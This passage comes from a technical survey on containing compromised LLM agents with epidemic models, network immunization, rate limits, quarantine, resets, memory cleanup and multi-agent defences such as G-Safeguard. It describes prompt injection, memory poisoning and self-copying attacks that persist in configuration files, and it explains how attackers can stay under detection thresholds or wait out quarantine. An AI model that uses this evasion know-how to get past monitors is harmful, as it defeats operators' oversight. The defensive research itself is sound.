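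Zhang and Prakash, in *Data-Aware Vaccine Allocation over Large Networks*, start from a known set of infected nodes and ask which healthy ones to immunize. Their algorithm, DAVA, has five steps:

1. Merge all the infected nodes into one. If a healthy node has two infected contacts that would each infect it with probability 0.2, its link to the merged node gets a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.
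2. For each healthy node, find the nodes that every path from the infection to it must pass through. Arrange the results as a tree with the infection at the root.
3. Estimate how many infections each node directly below the root would prevent if it were immune. The best choice is always among these nodes.
4. Immunize the best one and remove it from the graph.
5. Rebuild the tree and repeat until the doses run out.

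Suppose a compromised agent sends work to two researchers, who both report to one editor, and the editor instructs ten writers. The compromised agent never contacts the editor directly, but everything that reaches the writers passes through the editor. If every contact spreads the compromise, isolating the editor protects 11 agents (the editor and the ten writers), while isolating one researcher protects only that researcher.

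Zhang and Prakash's algorithms left up to ten times as many nodes healthy as competing methods did. Their running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of doses times the size of the network. Zhang and Prakash note that the problem is trivial if there are enough doses for every direct contact of the infected nodes, but their test networks had 10 to 250 times too many contacts for ten doses to cover. A small group of agents might have few enough contacts, in which case the operator could briefly rate-limit every contact of a confirmed case.

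DAVA can't be applied directly to agents, because it immunizes only healthy nodes. An operator who knew exactly which agents were compromised would isolate those instead. Protecting the healthy agents around them is useful mainly when the compromise can also spread from another source, such as a carrier that nobody has withdrawn, another company's agent or a compromised agent the detector missed.

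In separate work from 2014, Zhang and Prakash dealt with missed cases by combining confirmed infections with a probability of infection for everyone else. They show that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, and offer several approximate algorithms. For agents, belief propagation could supply the probabilities. The operator could then use them to draw a few thousand possible sets of compromised agents, simulate the spread from each set, and choose the actions that do best on average.

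### Missing and false links

The accuracy of a position ranking depends on the accuracy of the graph used to compute it. *Immunization Strategies in Networks with Missing Data* (2020) notes that few earlier studies had considered incomplete networks, and tests how well several strategies limit outbreaks when much of the network is unobserved. It also considers how missing data can affect random strategies such as acquaintance immunization, which are still limited to recorded contacts.

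The harm from missing links depends on which links are missing. If the logs in the 100-agent network missed a random half of all links, the hubs would appear to have about ten links each and the other agents about one, so the ranking would hardly change. But if five of the hubs did nearly all their work through a service that nobody logged, they would look like ordinary agents. Isolating the five visible hubs would then leave R at about 1.1, and the operator would not know which of the other 95 agents to isolate next. The second kind of gap seems more likely in practice, because unplanned links like those that Wu and colleagues found can affect many agents at once.

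A graph can also show a false hub when several nodes are mistaken for one. Chen and colleagues ran NetShield on a network of computer scientists who had written papers together, and one of the most important nodes was "Wei Wang". The database listed 49 different people with that name, and the researchers had treated them as one person who connected distant fields. Agents that share a credential could likewise appear as one agent in an operator's logs. An operator can avoid this mistake by checking that an agent with a surprisingly high rank is a single agent before isolating it.

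### One rule for suspicion and position

To use both kinds of information, the operator can extend the cost rule for a single agent by writing out the harm that the agent would cause through others:

net value = e × p × (direct harm + expected onward harm) − c

The symbols *e*, *p* and *c* mean the same as before. The operator takes the action with the highest net value, if that value is above zero.

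Consider a hub with a 10% chance of being compromised and a leaf, an agent that almost nobody reads, with a 60% chance. If compromised, the hub would do direct harm of 40 and convert about four of its 20 contacts, each of which would lead to two more conversions. If each of these 12 agents did harm of 30, the hub's total would be 400. The leaf's total would be 30. Isolation averts 95% of the harm and a rate limit averts 60%. Isolating the hub causes a loss of 60 and rate-limiting it causes a loss of 6. For the leaf, the losses are 5 and 1.

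| Agent | p × total harm | Net value of a rate limit | Net value of isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.1 × 400 = 40 | 0.6 × 40 − 6 = 18 | 0.95 × 40 − 60 = −22 |
| Leaf | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.6 × 18 − 1 = 9.8 | 0.95 × 18 − 5 = 12.1 |

The operator should rate-limit the hub and isolate the leaf. A rule based only on suspicion would act on the leaf but might leave the hub unrestricted, even though the hub has the larger expected loss. If the rule considered only connections, it would isolate the hub and cause losses far greater than the harm averted.

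Onward harm is the hardest input to estimate, but the estimate often doesn't have to be accurate. A rate limit remains the best of these actions for the hub as long as the hub's total harm is between 100 and about 1,540. The probability matters more, because isolation would be better if the hub's *p* rose above 39%.

The value of *p* should also include the chance that the agent becomes compromised before the operator's next review. Suppose that the hub has a 2% chance of being compromised now, that it reads from three minor agents that each have a 50% chance, and that *T* is 0.2. The chance that the hub is compromised by the next review is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9³, or about 29%. Using the current 2% would make a rate limit seem not worthwhile, even though it would prevent far more harm than it causes.

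### Why each choice changes the next

Isolating those three minor agents would stop them from reaching the hub and return the hub's probability of compromise to about 2%. At that probability, a rate limit would avert harm of 4.8 but cause a loss of 6, so the operator would do better not to limit the hub. An operator relying on net values calculated before the three isolations would still limit it.

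Net value must also be recalculated when two agents are on the same route. Suppose that an inbox has a 50% chance of carrying an attack. A planner reads the inbox and instructs a coordinator, which instructs ten workers, and every contact passes the attack on. If each worker would do harm of 20, and the planner and coordinator would do none, the expected harm is 100. Isolating either the planner or the coordinator causes a loss of 40 and protects all ten workers, for a net value of 60. Isolating both protects the same ten workers but causes a loss of 80, so the net value falls to 20.

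The usual remedy is greedy selection, in which the operator makes the best single choice, recalculates and chooses again. In this case, the operator correctly isolates one agent and stops.

Greedy selection can fail when an attack can reach the same agents by parallel routes. Suppose instead that two planners read the inbox and both instruct the same ten workers. Isolating only one planner has a net value of −40, because the attack still reaches the workers through the other. Isolating both has a net value of 20. An operator who considers one agent at a time would isolate neither.

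The two cases differ in whether choices have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. If an isolation is never worth more after others have been made, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible benefit for a given number of isolations. NetShield's score has this property, but Zhang and Prakash show that the number of infections prevented does not, using a counterexample similar to the example of the two planners. However, *Overcoming Non-Submodularity* (2024) proves that the departure from diminishing returns is limited in sparse networks, so greedy selection still comes within a constant factor of the best result.

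Greedy selection is therefore reasonably safe when agents have few contacts and few alternative routes between them. It is riskier in teams where several agents instruct the same workers. In those teams, the operator should also test pairs of agents that share readers, and include carriers among the options. In the second example, closing the inbox at a cost below 80 would be better than isolating both planners. The 63% guarantee covers only the benefit. Once costs are subtracted, greedy selection can do much worse, which is another reason to check a few combinations by hand.

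### Hubs also do the useful work

The main objection to quarantining hubs is that they have many links because other agents need them, so isolating them may stop the service along with the attack. The same message between agents often carries both the task and the attack, whereas in a human epidemic the contacts that spread disease are at least partly separate from the work people do.

Part of the answer is to weight each removal by the disruption it causes. If isolating a hub in the 100-agent network were ten times as disruptive as isolating an ordinary agent, isolating the six hubs would be as disruptive as isolating 60 ordinary agents. The 52 random isolations would include about five hubs and be as disruptive as isolating 99 ordinary agents. Isolating hubs would remain the least disruptive way to reduce R until isolating one was 190 times as disruptive as isolating an ordinary agent.

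Other networks are less favourable to this approach. In *Generalized Network Dismantling*, Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2018) studied how to break up networks when each node has its own weight, representing the burden of removing it. On a social network for hamster owners, they made a node's weight proportional to its number of links. A leading method that ignores weights removed only 5% of the nodes, but these accounted for 40% of the links, and 80% of the network's largest connected group remained. Removing random nodes with the same total weight left about 75%. Ren and colleagues' own method left 62%, largely by avoiding the hubs.

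The method divides the network by removing nodes whose total removal penalty is low. It weights each link by the penalties of the two nodes it joins, then uses an eigenvector to split the network into two parts connected by links with low total weight. It removes a low-penalty set of nodes that covers those links, then divides each part in the same way. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. In a test on the world's airports, with penalties based on passenger numbers, shrinking the largest connected group to 80% of its size meant closing airports with 6% of traffic. The method that ignored penalties had to close airports with 25% of traffic.

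These results partly differ from the 100-agent calculation because Ren and colleagues measured how far the network had broken up. That is the right measure if almost every contact spreads the compromise, but otherwise R can fall below 1 while most of the network is still connected. Dividing a fleet into separate groups also stops work from passing between them, and estimating the loss from quarantine one agent at a time leaves this out.

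An operator may also be able to exempt certain agents from quarantine. *Network dismantling* (2016) found that large networks have a very large number of removal sets close to the smallest possible size, and studied a version of its algorithm that must avoid marked nodes. If a fleet has a similar variety of good solutions, the operator can mark the agents that have to keep running and look for the best set among the rest. This is less likely to work if a single planner connects all the other agents.

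Cutting links is often better than isolating agents. In the earlier network with one-way links, ten hubs each read from 20 agents and write to 20, while the other 90 agents read from two and write to two. With *T* at 0.2, R is 2.3. Bringing it below 1 takes seven isolations, which close about 228 of the 380 links. Alternatively, the operator could leave every agent running and reduce the number of agents that each hub reads from 20 to 7:

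R = 0.2 × (10 × 7 × 20 + 90 × 2 × 2) / 380 ≈ 0.93

This closes only 130 links. The hubs could still instruct most of their readers, though they would know less about what the other agents were doing. Closing these links would not help if a hub were already compromised, because the hub would go on sending instructions.

*Eigen-Optimization on Large Graphs by Edge Manipulation*, by Chen, Tong and colleagues, studies how to choose links to change the largest eigenvalue. A simple version scores each link by multiplying the eigenvector entries of the two agents it joins, which tends to work well for a single link but is less reliable for several at once. *Approximation Algorithms for Reducing the Spectral Radius to Control Epidemic Spread*, by Saha, Adiga and colleagues, gives algorithms for the same goal with proven limits on how far they fall short of the best solution. None of these methods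 accounts for what a link is for. An operator would want to start by cutting links that carry little work, such as a worker's unused permission to write to the planner's memory. Later experiments with language-model agents give some idea of how much work such pruning loses.

The operator can also reduce the loss from isolating an agent by keeping a clean replacement ready. In the earlier example, isolating the hub would avert harm of 38, and a rate limit has a net value of 18, so isolation becomes the better choice if a standby reduces the loss from 60 to below 20. No published study seems to have tested standby agents as a way to contain compromise. The replacement would need its own credentials and a memory that the suspect agent could not have written to. It should not simply take over the old agent's queue, because it could inherit unfinished harmful work, as the agents did in Wu and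 colleagues' tests.

An operator who has no standby and can't cut the important links should inspect the hub first. In the earlier example, a perfect and immediate inspection would reduce the hub's expected loss from 22 to 8, so it would be worth up to 14. Inspecting the leaf would be worth only 2, even though the leaf is six times as likely to be compromised. If there is time for only one inspection, the operator should isolate the leaf without inspecting it, and rate-limit the hub while a person or another system reads the hub's recent messages.

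## Rate limits, resets and temporary quarantine over time

An operator usually has to decide about an agent more than once, because new scores keep arriving and a clean agent may later read an infected file. The operator can also lift a rate limit or quarantine, so a mistaken restriction need only last until the next review. This makes short, mild actions more attractive than they would be if the operator had to decide once and for all. But a released agent may still be compromised, and a reset agent may become compromised again.

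### Delaying contact with strangers

The best-known rate limit for computer viruses dates from 2002. Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses* (2002), observed that an infected computer tries to reach as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and mostly returns to machines it already knows. Williamson therefore proposed slowing only the connections to new machines. Twycross and Williamson, in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version:

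1. The throttle keeps a list of the last five machines contacted. Connections to these go through at once.
2. If the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue.
3. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue. That machine replaces the oldest one on the list.
4. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections.

The throttle stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after a single connection got out. It took 5.4 seconds to stop a test worm that tried 20 new connections a second, and the worm made five connections in that time. A false alarm usually does very little harm, because the throttle delays a connection instead of refusing it. In preliminary trials, researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no slowdown.

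The throttle protects other machines from the one it runs on, so it works best when every machine has it. Without it, the Nimda worm infected all 16 machines on a test network in about 20 minutes. Installing the throttle on half of the machines barely slowed the worm. With the throttle on three-quarters of them, the worm reached about half of the machines in 20 minutes, and with it on all of them, the worm couldn't spread.

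Throttling also works without a map of the network. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues calculated in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* that stopping a virus by immunizing the best-connected users would require immunizing about 10% of users in a network of email address books, but 87% in a network of actual email traffic. A virus writer can choose which network the virus spreads through. Throttling works on either, provided that normal traffic looks different from a spreading infection. It only slows the infection, but they estimated that limiting computers to contacting one new machine a second would stretch a day of Nimda's spread to more than a year.

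### Limits for messages, files and tools

The equivalent for an agent's messages is to delay the first message to any agent that the sender hasn't written to recently. SC Media's *IM security virus throttling in scale free networks* describes a version for instant messages, with five regular contacts and two new ones a day. That pace probably suits agents better than one new contact a second, since a single message can compromise an agent.

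A limit on file writes should count new readers rather than files. One post on a board that 1,000 agents read is one write but creates up to 1,000 contacts. For tool calls, the operator can delay an agent's first use of a tool, website, database or account without delaying its routine calls.

The limit on an agent's contacts can be set from the reproduction number, the average number of other agents that each infected agent infects. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of automated trading systems, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against the most resistant model considered. At that rate, an infected agent would need at least ten contacts to infect more than one other on average. With 20 contacts, the chance of an outbreak reaches 85%. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi used a similar mathematical model in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* to design automatic containment for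 the early stages of a worm. In their model, each infection produces a random number of others.

If each contact succeeds with probability *p*, the operator should allow fewer than 1/*p* new contacts between a compromise and its detection. If *p* is 10.7% and detection takes three hours, the limit is three new contacts an hour. At the 40% success rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for their most resistant model, the limit is two new contacts in the entire three hours. Williamson's limit of one new contact a second would allow 10,800 in the same period.

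Some healthy agents will need a higher limit. A planner that starts 50 workers a day has to contact new agents as part of its job, so limits should differ by role, and agents in roles with high limits need closer inspection. Each agent's limit also has to cover all its channels combined. Otherwise, an agent that can't send a message may leave a file instead, much as OpenAI's agents used a software service as a message board.

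### Attacks that stay under the limit

A patient attacker can evade any rate limit by staying below it. Stafford and Li, in *Behavior-based Worm Detectors Compared*, tested six detectors on traffic from four networks. A worm could evade all six on every network if it made one connection attempt a minute and took its targets from information on the infected machine. Williamson's throttle would allow new contacts at sixty times that rate. Agents make this kind of attack easy because their instructions and memory often list the agents they work with.

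The throttle also doesn't delay attacks on familiar contacts, so a compromised planner can send instructions to its five regular workers immediately. An ordinary rate limit, which slows every message, helps here only if conversion tends to take several messages, because slowing later messages achieves little if the first usually succeeds. In the earlier network with *T* at 0.2, halving the rate of conversion attempts would lower *T* to about 0.11 and R from 2.1 to 1.1.

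Rate limits therefore work best in combination with other measures. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* models spread, R, as the product of five factors: the contact rate, the time an agent stays active, and the chances that the content arrives, succeeds and persists. A rate limit lowers the contact rate. Detecting a compromise and revoking the agent's credentials shortens the active time, and startup files that the agent can't change make persistence less likely. Halving each of these three factors would cut R to an eighth, from 2.1 to about 0.26.

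### Quarantine that ends automatically

*Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposes isolating a computer as soon as it looks suspicious and releasing it after a short fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it. A false alarm then interrupts a healthy computer only briefly, so the operator can use a more sensitive detector. If the detector can identify which network port triggered the alarm, the system blocks only that port. For an agent, the operator could similarly suspend a single tool or message channel.

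Suppose a detector flags a free agent at an average rate *a*, and each quarantine lasts for a time *D*. The agent alternates between free periods that average 1/*a* and quarantines of length *D*, so the share of its time spent isolated is:

aD / (1 + aD)

If the detector flags a compromised agent every 5 minutes and a clean one every 500, a quarantine of 10 minutes isolates compromised agents 67% of the time and clean ones 2%. Contact between them requires both to be free, so it falls to about a third (0.33 × 0.98). The table shows other values of *D*, starting from an R of 2.1:

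| Length of quarantine | Compromised agents isolated | Clean agents isolated | Contact that remains | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 1% | 50% | 1.04 |
| 10 minutes | 67% | 2% | 33% | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 6% | 13% | 0.28 |
| 60 minutes | 92% | 11% | 7% | 0.14 |

Temporary quarantine can't end a compromise by itself, so the figures for R assume that something else, such as a reset, eventually does. Zou and colleagues simulated a worm like Slammer, which had infected about 75,000 computers in 2003. When infected computers were isolated two-thirds of the time but never cleaned, the worm still spread through the whole population, but took about three times as long. When staff also cleaned 1% of infected computers each second, quarantine lowered the peak share infected from 58% to 23%, according to the paper's equations.

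The formula also assumes that the detector repeatedly flags every compromised agent. If it never flags a fifth of them, a 10-minute quarantine leaves R at 0.96 instead of 0.69. A healthy agent whose unusual work triggers a flag after every 20 minutes of work would spend a third of its time isolated, so repeated flags on the same agent should lead to an inspection. Long quarantines also work slightly less well than the formula predicts while an outbreak is growing quickly, as Zou and colleagues found when they tripled *D* and flagged hosts a third as often.

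### When automatic release is dangerous

Automatic release suits worms that do most of their harm by spreading, but it is much riskier for an agent that can do something irreversible in minutes. Suppose a compromised agent needs two minutes outside quarantine to delete a database, and the detector takes 5 minutes on average to flag it. The agent has a 67% chance of succeeding before the first flag. If it is released after every 10-minute quarantine, it gets about four periods outside quarantine in the first hour, and the chance that at least one is long enough is about 99%.

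A longer quarantine only postpones the agent's next attempt, so the operator should keep the agent isolated until someone has inspected it. The agent should also need approval for irreversible actions from the start, because even its first period outside quarantine is usually long enough for it to take one.

Automatic release is more reasonable for an agent whose mistakes others can undo, such as one that summarises documents. For agents between these cases, the operator can restore only some permissions when the timer runs out. The agent regains messaging and read access, but can't delete, pay or publish until it has been inspected. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for agents that have just read untrusted content.

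### Why reset agents become compromised again

A reset doesn't make an agent any harder to compromise. Epidemiologists use the susceptible-infected-susceptible model for diseases that leave no immunity, and Wu and colleagues likewise treat a reset session as susceptible again. Let β be the number of agents that a compromised agent converts per hour while nearly all others are clean, and let γ be the rate at which the operator resets compromised agents. Then R = β/γ. If R is above 1 and all agents mix freely, the share of agents that stay compromised in the long run is:

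1 − 1/R

Suppose each compromised agent converts 0.3 others per hour. If the operator takes ten hours on average to find and reset one, R is 3 and two-thirds of the fleet stays compromised. Taking five hours halves that share to one-third. The outbreak dies out only if the average falls below three hours and 20 minutes, and an operator who is even slightly slower than that will go on resetting agents indefinitely.

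Zhang and colleagues project the same pattern for their self-copying attack, where cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle leaves 95–97% of the population infected. Restarting an agent did not remove the malicious instructions from its configuration file in any of 90 trials with five restarts each, and the instructions ran again after 78–90% of restarts. When the agent's tools ran in a disposable container, changes to that file disappeared with the session and the attack never took hold. However, this also stops the agent from saving legitimate changes to its configuration. None of the 82 public configuration files they analysed had this protection switched on.

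### The order of resets

Suppose that ten compromised agents all exchange messages, and that each compromised agent has a 5% chance per hour of compromising each clean one. Resetting one agent an hour barely helps. The first agent to be reset still exchanges messages with nine compromised agents, so it has a 37% chance of being compromised again within the hour. By the time the operator has reset all ten once, seven or eight are compromised again. Resetting all ten at once leaves none compromised, provided that nothing else that can spread the compromise remains, such as a shared file. If the agents share a file that has a 20% chance per hour of compromising each clean agent that reads it, about eight are compromised again after four hours, so the operator has to remove the file as part of the same reset.

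Resetting a whole group interrupts its service, so engineers often prefer to stagger recoveries. In *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, Hammar and Stadler (2024) designed a system for services that run on several identical copies. The service needs at least 2f + 1 + k copies to keep working correctly with up to *f* copies compromised or crashed and *k* more recovering. Tolerating two failures while recovering one copy at a time therefore takes six copies. Staggering makes sense in their model because each copy is compromised independently, an assumption they justify by distance and differences in software. Compromises are far from independent among agents that share a model and read one another's work.

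The contact graph can help reconcile the two approaches. If influence runs only one way, the operator can withdraw the carriers first and then reset writers before their readers, so no agent returns to a compromised source. Agents that influence one another in a loop should be reset together. In a large fleet, the operator can reset one tightly connected group at a time and keep its links to the other groups closed until they are clean too.

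### What to clear and what to restore

Researchers have proposed fewer safeguards for recovery than for prevention. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature, of which only two dealt with recovery and another 14 with correcting a compromised state.

An agent can accept a correction and later relapse because the malicious entry is still in its memory, as *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening or summarising memory doesn't reliably remove malicious instructions. A malicious entry also may not look like an instruction. For example, the attack in *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants false records of past successes, which influence the agent until someone cleans or rebuilds the memory. Deleted memories can also return from copies stored elsewhere, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM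 Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores among the possible sources.

Deleting only the bad entries is difficult. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested selective repair across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The repair removed the malicious memory and kept the good ones in only 56.1% of cases, and the more common failure was losing good memories. Rebuilding from an old copy is safer if the copy predates the compromise. If the time from compromise to detection is exponentially distributed with a mean of two hours, a copy from two hours before the alarm has a 37% chance of being contaminated, and one from six hours before has a 5% chance. *SafeHarness* (2026) sensibly includes memory in its saved copies, but it restores the most recent one, which is safe only when detection is fast.

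Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new problems. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent removes malware from a set of files and records that they are clean. A rollback then restores the infected files but keeps the "clean" verdict, so the agent releases them. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays someone just before a crash. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it sends it again with a new reference number, and the bank accepts it as a second payment.

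These failures suggest different treatment for each part of an agent's state:

| Part | During the reset | Before the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and unfinished work | Clear | Restate the task from the user's original request |
| Long-term memory | Return to a copy older than the compromise | Add later entries only after checking their source |
| Startup instructions and tools | Reinstall from the operator's own copy | Make them read-only if possible |
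| Credentials | Revoke | Issue new ones |
| Shared files | Withdraw | Check the originals, then regenerate summaries and indexes |
| Past security verdicts | Discard | Repeat the checks |
| Record of outside actions | Keep | Compare it with the outside service before retrying anything |

### Deciding from a running probability

Repeated scores let an operator keep a running probability that each agent is compromised. Before each new score, the operator raises the probability slightly to allow for a new compromise, then uses the score to update it by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose an agent starts with a 1% probability of being compromised and has a 1% chance per hour of becoming compromised. The detector again flags 90% of compromised agents and 15% of clean ones. One flag raises the probability to 11%, a second to 44% and a third to 83%. Under the thresholds in the earlier four-action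 example, the operator would rate-limit the agent after the first flag, reset it after the second and isolate it after the third. If the operator took none of these actions and the agent then passed a check, the probability would fall from 83% to 37%. As before, three flags on the same harmless file should count as one.

Quickest detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare. A standard method keeps a running total of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, never lets it fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it passes a limit. Here a flag adds 1.79 and a pass subtracts 2.14, so with a limit of 5, three flags in a row raise the alarm. If a stealthy attacker cuts the detection rate to 30%, the total falls by about 1 per check on average and may never reach the limit. With likelihood ratios recalculated for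 a 30% rate, the total rises by only 0.07 per check on average and takes roughly 70 checks to reach the limit.

Rohloff and Basar applied this method to computer worms and proved that passively watching only local addresses can't reveal a global outbreak both quickly and with few false alarms. An operator should therefore also look for weak signs across the whole fleet.

Neither method chooses an action. Researchers do that with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the true state is hidden, each action affects what happens next, and the aim is to minimise total loss over time. The best policy needs only the current probabilities of the hidden states, not the full history, and in many such problems it is to act once a probability crosses a threshold. This threshold can differ from the one for a single decision. For example, waiting may be better if another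 score is due in a minute and little harm can happen before then, and a reset is less useful if reinfection is likely.

In Hammar and Stadler's system, each copy of a service is healthy, compromised or crashed, and a controller receives only the number of security alerts. At each step, the controller either waits or recovers the copy by replacing it with a fresh one, which may become compromised straight away. A second controller decides when to add more copies. Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy is to recover a copy when its probability of compromise passes a threshold. Existing systems often recover copies at fixed intervals or wait for an administrator. On a test bed with ten types of network intrusion, Hammar and Stadler's system achieved higher availability at lower operating cost than leading alternatives.

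Other models allow a series of responses. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender has a limited number of defensive actions and must decide when to use each. The defender earns 1 point for every step of normal service, loses 10 for every step of intrusion, and earns 50 for stopping the intrusion. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses the same kinds of reward. An operator would have to replace these values with its own.

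The main obstacle for a fleet of agents is its size. If agents can compromise one another, the controller has to consider them jointly, and 30 agents have about a billion combinations of clean and compromised. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for large systems. It represents the uncertainty by a sample of possible states, groups similar situations to calculate a rough policy in advance, and improves that policy during operation by simulating the results of each action. When the system changes, the method updates the simulator without repeating the advance calculation. This seems well suited to fleets in which agents and links change daily.

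*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) uses a language model to propose several responses, simulate the recovery after each and estimate how long recovery would take. This helps filter out actions that achieve nothing, but the same model makes the proposals and the estimates, so the estimates may repeat mistakes in the proposals.

### When the attacker knows the threshold

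The POMDP models above treat an intrusion as a random event. But an attacker who knows the threshold can keep an agent's estimated probability of compromise just below it, or stay quiet during a quarantine and act once the agent is released. The problem then becomes a game in which each side's best policy depends on the other's. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) studies this kind of game.

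One defence is to choose limits that work even if the attacker knows them, such as a limit on new contacts that keeps R below 1. To deal with hidden compromises, the operator can set a maximum time between resets regardless of the scores, as Hammar and Stadler do. A daily reset that also replaces credentials and cleans carriers would limit even an undetectable compromise to a day.

Randomness also helps. If every agent has a 5% chance per hour of a full inspection, a compromised agent has only a 29% chance of going a day without one, however well it behaves. The operator can randomize the length of quarantines so that an attacker can't plan around the release. An agent's estimated probability of compromise should carry over when it leaves quarantine, because resetting it to the fleet average would reward an attacker for waiting.

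### Conditions for release

Time in quarantine is poor evidence that an agent is clean, since an isolated agent has little opportunity to misbehave. An operator should release an agent only when these conditions hold:

1. The operator has closed the route by which the compromise arrived. If nobody knows the route, the agent has been rebuilt from a state older than any plausible one.
2. The agent has new credentials, and the old ones no longer work.
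3. The agents and files that it will read are clean, or its links to them are still closed.
4. The restored state has passed fresh security checks.
5. The probability of compromise is below a release threshold.

The release threshold depends on how much harm the agent could do. Suppose that holding an agent until a reliable inspection finishes does 2 units of harm, and releasing it while it is compromised does 100. Releasing it early is worthwhile only if the probability that it is compromised is below 2%. If the operator withholds its most dangerous permissions, so that it could do only 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 10%.

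*SafeHarness* restores permissions in stages, for example one level after every five safe actions, and relaxes monitoring as it does so. Five actions may be too few. If the detector catches only 30% of a stealthy attacker's actions, five clean results reduce a 30% probability of compromise to about 14%, and 20 are needed to bring it below 1%. If the attacker is deliberately waiting, clean results are no evidence that the agent is safe. The operator should therefore keep monitoring at full strength until after the last permission is restored, and restore permissions that allow irreversible harm only after an inspection.

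If an agent can't meet these conditions, the operator can keep its state for investigators and give its task to a new session instead of returning the agent to work. Usually, only the old agent's memory and unfinished work are lost.

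## How quarantine performs in experiments with language-model agents

Several research groups have built defences that look for compromised agents in a team, then cut them off, replace them or correct their messages. In tests, cutting off flagged agents usually stops most of the spread, but correcting or replacing them tends to save more of the team's work. Most tests use small teams in which more than a third of the agents are attackers, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many healthy agents an operator would isolate in a large fleet.

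### The standard test

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that most later studies have adopted. In the usual version, eight agents, three of them attackers, answer a question separately, then exchange messages for three rounds and can change their answers. The agents are connected in a chain, tree, star or random network.

The attackers work in one of three ways. In prompt injection, they argue for a wrong answer to a quiz question or a maths problem. In a tool attack, they pass on a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. In a memory attack, they have false documents in their memory and try to convince the other agents of the contents.

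The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of agents that give a wrong answer or follow the malicious instruction. This rate seems to exclude the attackers, since it sometimes starts at zero. Honest mistakes count as wrong answers, so the rate would be high on difficult questions even with a perfect defence. Most studies also report task success, usually the share of questions that a majority of the agents get right.

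### Cutting the links of flagged agents

At the end of each round, G-Safeguard converts each agent's replies and the messages sent along each link into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network uses these lists to estimate the probability that each agent is compromised. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of every flagged agent. This is weaker than full isolation because a flagged agent can still receive messages and use its tools.

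The following attack success rates are for random networks and models from 2024:

| Attack | Model | Before any messages | After three rounds, undefended | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (general-knowledge quiz) | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% | 29% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27% | 41% | 27% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 76% | 32% |
| Tool attack | GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 26% | 3% |
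| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5% | 18% | 24% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 50% | 27% |
| Memory attack | GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 15% | 11% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10% | 42% | 30% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 31% | 12% |

In most rows, G-Safeguard held the rate close to its level before the agents exchanged any messages. Cutting links can do little better than this, because it stops agents from misleading one another but doesn't correct their mistakes.

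The exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku under tool attacks. In all four types of network, more agents followed the malicious instruction with the defence than without it. Wang and colleagues don't explain why. They trained the detector only on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, so it may have cut off healthy Claude agents whose messages would have helped the others resist.

The same detector worked on larger teams without retraining. The attack success rate fell from 26% to 0% with 20 agents, from 51% to 12% with 65, and from 23% to 2% with 80. Wang and colleagues report the detector's accuracy but not its false-alarm rate. With the models it handled worst, accuracy was above 75% in most memory-attack tests. If three of eight agents are attackers, a detector that labeled every agent healthy would be 62.5% accurate.

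### Treating infected agents differently from attack sources

INFA-Guard, the defence built by Zhou and colleagues, also uses a graph neural network, but it gives each agent one probability of being an attack source and another of being infected. To recognise infection, it uses both the agent's latest reply and how that reply differs from the previous one.

INFA-Guard then checks its results against the contact graph. An infected agent should have at least one compromised neighbour. If a suspected agent has none, is more than two links from any known source and isn't becoming more suspicious, INFA-Guard treats it as a false alarm. Otherwise, it also flags the most suspicious neighbour. This check probably prevents some false quarantines, but it relies on the graph being complete. An agent infected through an unrecorded shared file might have no compromised neighbour on the graph, so INFA-Guard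 could wrongly clear it.

The defence replaces each source with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. It leaves infected agents in place and has another language model rewrite their replies. Each copy has the same role as the healthy agent it came from, which does no harm when every agent is answering the same quiz question. In a software team, though, the defence could replace the only tester with a second coder.

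Zhou and colleagues tested whether a defence needs to deal with infected agents as well as the attackers that infected them. They introduced attackers for one round, then defended against either the attackers alone or both groups. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the infected agents remained. In those runs, attack success also rose between the first and third rounds, by 7% for memory attacks and 5% for tool attacks, even though the defence had dealt with the attackers.

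### Does removing agents work better than correcting them?

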